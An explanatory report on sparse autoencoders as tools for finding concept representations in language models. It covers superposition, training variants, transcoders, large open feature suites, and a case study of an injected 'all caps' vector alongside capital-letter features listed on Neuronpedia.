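# Sparse autoencoder features as units of concept representation in language models

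## Why researchers look for concepts inside a language model's activations

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that continue a text one piece at a time. Their developers design the training process, but not what the network learns from it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a trained network to try to work out how it produces its output. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network trained on a language model's internal activity. It splits that activity into thousands or millions of parts, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many of the parts seem to stand for something a person would recognise, such as text in capital letters or the Golden Gate Bridge.

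It is harder to tell whether a language model itself works with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the first detailed demonstrations of the method, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, Claude's developer, asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of such features or whether the features are only a convenient description after the fact. They took no position. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list among the field's aims monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting what they will do in situations nobody has tried. Both are much easier if the labels researchers give to features match what the model computes.

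### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can take in information from a nearby "river". The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, processes each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a table of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second table. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the MLP's neurons. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a neuron is either inactive or active to some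 degree.

Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this running vector, which they call the residual stream, as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but far more neurons than that communicate through it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below therefore contain about 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and the layers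 above contain as many again.

An activation is the vector that a layer produces for one token. Examples include the residual stream at the word "river" after layer 20 and the list of neuron values inside an MLP. One could rotate the residual stream's whole space, rotate the weights that connect to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically with different numbers in every entry. There is therefore little point in asking what a single entry means. MLP neurons differ because ReLU acts on each of them separately, which gives some reason to hope that a neuron might mean something by itself.

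### Concepts as directions

If the entries of the residual stream mean nothing individually, a concept must sit in the vector in some other way. The leading proposal is the linear representation hypothesis: a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the strength of the concept to how far the activation extends along it. To read the strength off, one multiplies the activation and the direction entry by entry and adds up the products, an operation called projection. In the strongest form of the idea, an activation h is approximately a weighted sum of such directions,

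h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction for one concept and each α is how strongly that concept is present in the text.

The idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as though the same difference separated male words from female ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) extended the claim to neural networks in general and gave a reason to expect it. Most of a network's arithmetic is multiplication and addition, so the next layer can pick out information stored along a direction in a single step. Chris Olah, who co-wrote that paper, later dropped the requirement that each concept occupy a single direction. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he kept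 the name "linear" for two properties: concepts combine by addition, and scaling corresponds to intensity.

Word-vector arithmetic is less reliable than its fame suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but under 30% on a larger one. The evidence for language models is better but mixed. Researchers have found directions for sentiment and for the latitude and longitude of places, among other things, but they have also found the days of the week arranged in a circle. The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, is therefore false for at least some models. There is plenty of support for the weak version, that some concepts are directions, though Lee and colleagues point out that it is so loose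 that hardly any result could refute it. Researchers can test a more specific claim about a particular concept, in a particular layer of a particular model, on a stated set of texts.

Researchers can miss a concept in a model's activations if they test for the wrong one. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. They trained probes (simple classifiers that predict a labelled property from an activation) to tell black pieces from white ones, but these were only 62 to 75% accurate. Probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but relative to the player whose turn it was, so anyone who had tested only for black and white would have concluded that it had no linear representation of the board.

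### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The simplest place to look for concepts is the single neuron. Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one recognisable thing. Many others are polysemantic. They respond to several things with no apparent connection, so researchers learn very little from knowing that one is active. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

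Elhage and colleagues offered an explanation in 2022, called the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network has more useful features to represent than it has dimensions, so it stores them along overlapping directions, and any one neuron takes part in representing many of them. They demonstrated this in a toy network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

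A model can represent more features than it has dimensions only if those features are rarely active at the same time. Suppose three features are represented by directions in a plane, placed 120 degrees apart so that the projection of any one onto another is −½. If a single feature is active with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU recovers the feature perfectly by turning the negative readings into zeros. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and the result is the same as if none were active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to illustrate that no decoder can recover the features in such a case.

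A space of n dimensions holds only n directions that are exactly perpendicular, but the number that are nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.03 in size, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features this way. Suppose at most k features are active at once, each with strength no greater than 1, and every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k. The reading of any one feature then picks up less than ε of noise from all the others together. A layer with on the order of k² log m dimensions has room for m such directions, and the paper proves that simple projection cannot do much better. Squaring the number of stored features therefore requires only about twice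 the width, while doubling the number active at the same time requires about four times the width.

That result shows that there is room for superposition, but not whether trained models use it. Polysemantic neurons don't settle the question, since they can arise without superposition. Two features may have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, in which case both neurons respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. Training can also favour a polysemantic neuron when nothing is in superposition, because it can give a lower loss. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model can predict that token with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about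 0.8. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and some researchers disputed it altogether that year, arguing that single neurons are readable as they stand. The hypothesis has nonetheless guided research in the field. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, using overlapping directions, then a method that can find only as many directions as there are dimensions will miss some concepts. Sparse autoencoders became popular because they don't have this limit.

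### Three meanings of "feature"

This report has so far used "feature" for whatever a network stores, and other papers use the word just as loosely. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively chose a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. Garg and colleagues treat a feature as a function of the text alone, which exists whether or not any model does. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), the word now most often means a direction that a sparse autoencoder has learned. These three meanings need separate names.

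An SAE feature is one learned unit of a sparse autoencoder, with a rule for when it fires and a direction that it adds to the autoencoder's output. An underlying feature is a variable that the language model uses in its computation, whether or not any autoencoder has found it. Many papers call an SAE feature a latent to avoid confusing the two. A concept is a category that a person can state, such as "text in capitals".

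A concept, an underlying feature and an SAE feature can each exist without the others. The Othello network had an underlying feature for "my piece" but no equally clean one for the concept "black piece". Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by using Fourier transforms. Its variables were real, but nobody had a concept for them until researchers analyzed the network. An SAE feature also depends on how the autoencoder was trained, while an underlying feature does not. In the same review, Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on ordinary web text generally lack a good unit for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts have one.

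Much of the excitement about sparse autoencoders rests on treating their features as human concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) identifies a tension in Anthropic's own account, which sharply distinguishes the extracted features from human concepts yet relies on the two matching to learn anything about the model.

### Five demands on an SAE feature

Calling a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature one of the model's concepts implies that the feature's activation tracks a property, that later layers use the feature, and that it represents a single variable. No single experiment can establish all three. A property may be easy to read from an activation even if later layers never use it, and a direction that changes the output when researchers intervene on it may still combine several variables.

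1. The unit should fire for its concept and for little else. Nicholas Turner and colleagues, in the same 2024 update from Anthropic, split this into specificity, the chance that the concept is present given that the unit fires, and sensitivity, the chance that the unit fires given that the concept is present. A unit that fires only on capitals but misses half of them has the first and lacks the second. Sensitivity is the harder one to measure, because someone has to find the cases where the unit stayed silent.

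2. Changing the unit should change the model's behaviour to match. For Bricken and colleagues, the effects of a feature on later layers ought to be consistent with the description of what activates it. If a unit fires on capitals, strengthening it should make the model write in capitals, or at least treat the text as if it were in capitals.

3. A different autoencoder should find it again. A variable that the model computes with was there before anyone trained an autoencoder, so a new random starting point or a somewhat larger dictionary of units should not make it vanish.

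4. It should combine sensibly with other units. If concepts add, then French text in capitals should activate a unit for French and a unit for capitals, and the sum of their directions should account for what the model does with it. Elhage and colleagues had the same intuition about what counts as basic: "cat" and "car" are features, whereas "cat plus car" is a mixture of them.

5. It should tell us more than a simpler tool or a random control would. People are good at seeing patterns in short lists of examples. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021, as Shi and colleagues recount, that the texts which most strongly activate a random direction look coherent about as often as those for a trained neuron. A tidy list of examples is therefore weak evidence until someone has made the same list for a direction that means nothing.

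## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to copy a language model's activations accurately while using only a few units for each activation. The training is not based on any of the five demands, and researchers find out afterwards whether the units correspond to anything.

### Encoding and decoding

Researchers first collect activations from one place in the language model, usually the residual stream after a certain layer. They run the model over a large body of text and save the activation vector for every token. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion MLP activation vectors from a one-layer model. Larger models offer a choice of layers. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. At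 OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 because they wanted one that had many features but wasn't yet specialised for predicting the next token. The autoencoder receives only the vectors, without the text they came from.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a list z with one number per SAE feature:

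z = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

The encoder subtracts a fixed vector b_d from the activation, multiplies the result by a table of weights W_e, adds an offset for each feature (the entries of b_e), and applies ReLU. Each row of W_e is a direction, so the multiplication amounts to one projection per feature. A feature fires when its number in z is above zero, and that number is its strength. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

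x̂ = W_d z + b_d = b_d + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each column d of W_d is the decoder direction of one feature, and together the columns make up the dictionary. Apart from the constant b_d, the reconstruction is the weighted sum that the linear representation hypothesis proposes, with learned directions in place of concept directions.

The list z is much longer than x, but nearly all of it is zeros. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen language models, describes autoencoders for an 8-billion-parameter model that turn each vector of 4,096 numbers into 65,536 strengths, of which only 50 or 100 can be above zero.

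### The loss

Training adjusts the weights and offsets, one batch of activations at a time, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, so it is smaller when the reconstruction is more accurate. The second, called an L1 penalty, increases with the total strength of the features, and in practice it leads the autoencoder to leave most features at exactly zero. The researchers choose the constant λ to set how much accuracy to give up for a sparser list.

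An autoencoder trained only for accuracy could learn features that are no easier to read than the original activation. It could give every entry of the activation two features, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, and copy every activation perfectly. A sparsity penalty can also be reduced without making the features any sparser, because halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each decoder direction at 1, while Templeton and colleagues multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

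Some features stop firing during training and never recover, because a feature that never fires doesn't affect the reconstruction and so gets no training signal. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it didn't fire over 10 million tokens. By that measure, about 2% of the features were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, and about 65% in their dictionary of 34 million. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues initialized each encoder direction to equal its decoder direction and added a small loss term that trains dead features to predict the remaining error. With both changes, only 7% of the features were dead in a dictionary of 16 million.

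The loss contains no term for concepts or meaning, or for what the language model does with the activation afterwards. Google DeepMind's public introduction to its *Gemma Scope* autoencoders describes a feature as "a detector that lights up whenever the AI recognizes a specific concept". This is an interpretation of what training produces, and researchers have to check it for each feature. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that features could in theory reflect patterns in the text that are irrelevant to how the network functions. They also saw an advantage in training without using a feature's effect on the model's output, because that effect can then serve as an independent test.

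A low loss doesn't show that an autoencoder has found structure in the activations. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with one feature active at a time, by having a direction for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table and would reveal no structure.

Some researchers take the model's later computation into account when training autoencoders. In *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) took a few finished autoencoders and trained them a little further with an extra term in the loss. They replaced the real activation in the language model with the reconstruction, and the term penalised any change in the model's predictions. This favours features that affect the output, but it doesn't measure whether a person could name them.

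### Three directions in a plane

A very small autoencoder can show where reconstruction goes wrong. Its decoder uses the three directions from the earlier superposition example, 120 degrees apart in a plane, each with length 1. Its encoder uses the same three directions, and all the offsets are zero.

| Activation | Projections onto d₁, d₂, d₃ | Strengths z | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
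| 2d₁ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2d₁ | 0 |
| d₁ + d₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂ | 0.25 |
| 2d₁ + d₂ | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | 1.5d₁ | 0.75 |

A feature that is present alone is reconstructed exactly, as before. When the first two features are present together, each projects −½ onto the other, so the encoder computes each strength as 0.5 instead of 1. The activation d₁ + d₂ has length 1. Its reconstruction points in the same direction but has length 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Researchers call this distortion interference. It is worse in the last row, where the first feature is twice as strong as the second and cancels it exactly, so the autoencoder does not detect the second feature.

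The decoder would rebuild d₁ + d₂ exactly from strengths of (1, 1, 0), but the encoder doesn't output them because it computes each strength separately with a single projection. Training can reduce such errors by shifting the encoder's directions and offsets, but the autoencoder then reconstructs other inputs somewhat less accurately. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the overlaps between directions are usually far smaller than ½, though a hundred features may be active instead of two.

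A more powerful encoder could search for the best combination of feature strengths. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods that do this but chose the simple encoder, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They were also concerned that a strong enough search might recover features from the activations that the language model itself can't access. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is computationally intractable in general, so the model can't be doing it. The simple encoder, a single layer of projections followed by ReLU, is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

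The same example shows how the penalty can favour the wrong features. A fourth decoder direction equal to d₁ + d₂ would also have length 1. With it, the autoencoder could rebuild d₁ + d₂ perfectly using either the first two features, both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or the fourth alone at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. If the first two features often occur together, the loss favours using a unit for the pair, even if the language model handles them as separate variables.

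### TopK, JumpReLU and other variants

The L1 penalty also reduces the strengths of features that should be active. If a single feature has true strength s and nothing interferes with it, the autoencoder chooses the strength z that minimises (s − z)² + λz, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at z = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 2 comes out as 1.8. Every feature stronger than 0.2 shrinks by the same amount, and any weaker feature is set to zero. It would be better to penalise the number of active features, known as L0, instead of their total strength, but that number changes in jumps, and gradient descent needs a penalty that changes smoothly.

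Gao and colleagues replaced the sparsity penalty with a TopK autoencoder, which keeps the k largest strengths for each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes the surviving strengths down. Researchers can also set the number of active features directly by choosing k, instead of searching for a λ that produces it. At equal sparsity, the TopK autoencoder reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version, and the margin grew with dictionary size.

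TopK uses the same number of features for every token, however much there is to represent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead. With 4,096 tokens in a batch and k = 32, the autoencoder keeps the 131,072 largest strengths across all the tokens. Some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. The tokens with the fewest features were mainly start-of-text markers, which carry hardly any information. A token's features shouldn't depend on which other tokens share its batch, so a fixed threshold replaces the ranking after training. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this method for all its autoencoders.

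*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU for sparse autoencoders, which gives each feature its own learned threshold. For example, a feature's projection might be about 2 when its concept is present and about 0.3 when it is absent, because of interference. Plain ReLU keeps the 0.3, so the feature is active when it should not be. Lowering the offset by 0.3 removes this false activation but also reduces the 2 to 1.7. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 sets the 0.3 to zero and leaves the 2 unchanged. The loss penalises the number of active features directly. A small change in a threshold usually has no effect on the loss for any single token, but the average loss over many tokens changes smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the tokens whose values fall close to the threshold.

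The differences between these methods are modest. On GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity that Bussmann and colleagues tried. It also did so on Google's larger Gemma 2 2B, but there JumpReLU's reconstructions worsened the language model's predictions less in most settings. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared randomly chosen features from JumpReLU, TopK and an earlier variant and found them about equally interpretable, so better reconstruction did not make the features easier to understand.

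Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, deal with a problem that comes from the size of the dictionary. As a dictionary grows, the pressure for sparsity can break a general feature such as "punctuation mark" into narrow ones such as "comma", or leave gaps in it where a narrow feature has taken over. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and require several nested groups to reconstruct the activation, each without help from later features:

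loss = ‖x − x̂(first m₁ features)‖² + ‖x − x̂(first m₂ features)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(all features)‖²

The earliest features contribute to every term of the loss, so they have to be useful across many kinds of text, while later ones can specialise. This makes the reconstruction slightly less accurate. A second training run may not produce the same features, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes.

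### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activation at one place in the model. To learn how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it, researchers have to trace its effect through all the MLP's neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function. They can measure the effect on one text, but it may be different on another.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the MLP with a wider, sparser imitation. A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like those of a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output:

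loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction. The direct effect of a feature in one layer's transcoder on a feature in a later layer's, at the same token, is then a simple product:

effect = (strength of the earlier feature) × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction)

The second factor depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every text. Researchers can also work out what a feature responds to from the weights alone, by projecting the model's starting vector for each token onto the feature's encoder direction. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it fires on surnames, mostly Polish ones. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE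 features, so transcoder features seemed no harder to interpret.

A later variant, the skip transcoder, adds a direct linear path from input to output, which frees the sparse features to capture the nonlinear part of what the MLP does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that a cross-layer transcoder reads the inputs of MLPs and learns to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs. All these transcoders are closer to the model's computation than an ordinary sparse autoencoder is, because they are trained to reproduce what a layer does. However, a transcoder can match an MLP's outputs without computing them in the same way.

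### From one layer to whole model families

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. This left open whether the method would work on a model that people used. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Within weeks, Gao and colleagues reported training a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. Both teams found that the loss fell predictably as they used more computation. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger language model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same accuracy.

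Claude and GPT-4 are proprietary, so outside researchers couldn't examine those features in the models themselves. Open releases have since made much of this work possible on other models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) covers every size of the open Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It provides JumpReLU autoencoders at three places in every layer (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream), along with skip transcoders, and Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training to build them. Most of the dictionaries have about 16,000 or 260,000 features, and some at four depths in each model have a million. Separate versions for the chat models were trained further on the models' own replies to users. The suite required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

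A set of dictionaries covering every layer can have more weights than the model itself. For the 8-billion-parameter model in *Qwen-Scope*, the encoder and decoder for one layer together have about 540 million weights, so a set for all 36 layers has about 19 billion. Collecting activations is no longer much of an obstacle, even for the largest open models. In *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model.

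Researchers have made much less progress on evaluating sparse autoencoders. McDougall and colleagues write that there is still no consensus on how to measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder or its features. They are now less excited about inventing new architectures than about using existing ones on practical problems.

### Inspecting a finished feature

A new feature is identified only by a number, such as 31,164,353 for the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary. To find out what a feature might represent, researchers run the language model and the autoencoder over a large collection of text, record how strongly the feature fires on each token, and read the passages with the highest values. The top passages for the Golden Gate Bridge feature all mention the bridge. Feature browsers usually also show passages with weaker activations, since these can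 look quite different from the top passages.

Nobody can read the top passages for millions of features, so researchers use a language model instead. McDougall and colleagues show it passages on which the feature fires and passages on which it doesn't, and ask for a short explanation of the difference, which becomes the automated label. To score the label, they give it to a model with a shuffled list of passages and ask which ones make the feature fire. The score therefore depends on which passages are in the list, and a label can score well without describing the feature exactly.

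Researchers can also examine a feature's effect on the model's output. A language model's last step multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the same matrix shows which tokens the feature promotes. Bricken and colleagues did this for a feature that fires on Arabic script. Nearly all tokens had scores near zero, but a small separate group, mostly Arabic characters and fragments of them, scored much higher. The calculation is close to exact in a one-layer model, but in the middle of a deep model it gives only the feature's direct effect on the output, because later layers also use the feature and can change its effect.

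All three methods involve starting from a feature and looking for a concept, but a researcher can also start from a concept and look for features. *Qwen-Scope* describes the usual procedure, in which the researcher writes one set of texts that have the relevant property and another that lack it, runs both through the autoencoder, and picks the features whose average strength differs most between the two.

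## The ALL CAPS example: a "loudness" vector and features for capital letters

Researchers can also find a direction without an autoencoder. They take the average activation on texts that have a property and subtract the average on matched texts that lack it, which gives a difference vector. A widely discussed example is the "all caps" vector in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), an Anthropic study of whether language models can report on their own internal states. When Lindsey added this vector to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1, the model described it as relating to loudness or shouting. Lindsey made the vector by subtraction alone, so it is not an SAE feature.

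### Making and injecting the vector

Lindsey gave the model one prompt containing text in capitals and one control prompt. For each, he recorded the residual stream at a single token, the colon after "Assistant" that comes just before the model's reply, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The vector is the difference between the two activations:

v = h(prompt in capitals) − h(control prompt)

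Whatever the two activations share cancels out. If an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, as the linear representation hypothesis proposes, what remains is

v ≈ (α₁ − β₁)φ₁ + (α₂ − β₂)φ₂ + (α₃ − β₃)φ₃ + …

where α and β are the strengths of each concept after the capitals prompt and the control prompt. Every concept whose strength differs contributes to the vector. Capital letters presumably do, but anger, urgency or the impression of reading a headline might contribute too. The colon isn't a capital letter itself, so its activation can reflect the capitals only through what attention has carried forward from the prompt. That could be the fact that the user is shouting as much as the form of the letters. Lindsey lists this among the study's limitations: the vectors may have other meanings for the model besides the intended one.

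Averaging over many texts, instead of using one pair of prompts as for the all-caps vector, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the team ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model, found the directions that explained half of the variance in those activations, and removed those directions from the vectors. They think some confounds probably remain.

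To inject the vector, Lindsey started a new conversation. The user's message explained that the writer could inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. From just before the question until the end of the reply, he added the vector to the residual stream at every token:

h′ = h + s·v

where s is the strength of the injection. With no injection, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it detected nothing. With the all-caps vector, it began by reporting what appeared to be an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. The report came first, before the reply contained anything that could have given the concept away, so the model couldn't have inferred the injection by reading its own words.

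Lindsey considers only the reply's detection of an injected thought and its general description of the concept to be verified. The model also called the thought "overly intense" and wrote that it stood out unnaturally. Lindsey warns that the model may have confabulated such details, probably because the wording of the prompt encouraged them. He also deliberately chose the example, including its prompts and injection strength, but did not pick the best of several replies.

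### Detecting an injection and naming it

To measure how often this works, Lindsey used one method to make vectors for 50 random words. For each word, he recorded the activation after "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. Anthropic's production models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. The 20% figure covers lower-case words such as "bread" and "poetry", not the all-caps vector, for which Lindsey showed only one reply.

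Most trials failed, in one of several ways. At low strengths the model usually denied that anything had happened. Sometimes the vector plainly influenced the denial, as when the model, after an injection of "ocean", remarked that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths the concept dominated the reply. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

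Lindsey tested whether an injected vector simply makes a model more likely to answer yes. The test used 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and Claude Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. The result may not hold for smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the whole effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to a general shift towards answering yes, which also appeared on ordinary factual questions.

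Detecting an injection seems to be separate from naming the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of the injected concept. Correct naming also fell sharply when they stopped adding the vector before the reply began. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and name the right concept only because the vector keeps pushing their output towards it. Lindsey's tests with random vectors fit this account. Claude Opus 4.1 reported 9 of 100 strong random injections, and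 the concepts it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", showed no discernible pattern.

If the same is true of the all-caps vector, the word "loudness" is evidence about which words the vector promotes. It is also some evidence about the vector's content, because "loudness" is hardly a default guess like "apple", but it doesn't show that the model uses this direction to represent loudness when it reads ordinary text.

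### How the detection works

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the detection through Google's Gemma 3 27B, using transcoder features from Gemma Scope 2. They found features in the later layers, which they call gates, that promote the answer "No". A typical gate is most active when there is no injection and weakens as the injection gets stronger. Features in the layers just after the injection, which they call evidence carriers, suppress the gates, so the model can report an injection instead of defaulting to "No". There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and different injected vectors activate different ones.

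The researchers tested this by resetting the gates to the values they have without an injection, while leaving the injected vector in place. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, so that it only had to name the concept. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, which suggests that naming relies largely on other parts of the network.

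The ability to tell injections from ordinary trials appeared during post-training. Macar and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, and found that false positives dropped to about zero only after direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In Gemma, removing a direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false positives from zero to 7.3%.

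Some evidence carriers are specific to a concept, such as one for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite". Others are more general, including several for emphatic interjections. The general ones might lead a model to describe many kinds of injection as intense, which would make a report of loudness less informative about capitals. Macar and colleagues worked with vectors for individual words, so their results don't show whether this happens.

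### Capital-letter features on Neuronpedia

Sparse autoencoders have produced many features that appear to relate to capital letters. On the website Neuronpedia, each feature has a page showing its automated labels, the tokens it most promotes and suppresses, and the share of tokens on which it fires. Transcoder features and neurons have similar pages, so a reader has to check which kind of unit a page describes.

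| Model and layer | Kind of unit | Automated labels | Some of the tokens it most promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 7 | SAE feature | "capital letters in text, potentially indicating headings, titles, or emphasis"; "acronyms and abbreviations" | IFIED, DIR, REC, MENT |
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | SAE feature | "text or phrases written in uppercase letters"; occurrences of the word "TEXT" | ingu, psychiat, Relic |
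| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | SAE feature | "instances of capitalized words"; references to "caps" | caps, icum, ules, capped |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 11 | SAE feature | "uppercase" | uppercase, .capitalize |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | Transcoder feature | "words and phrases in all caps, often in a heading"; "Random content" | Fordítás, PyObject |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 56 | Transcoder feature | "shout/scream/cry" | shout, shouts, scream |

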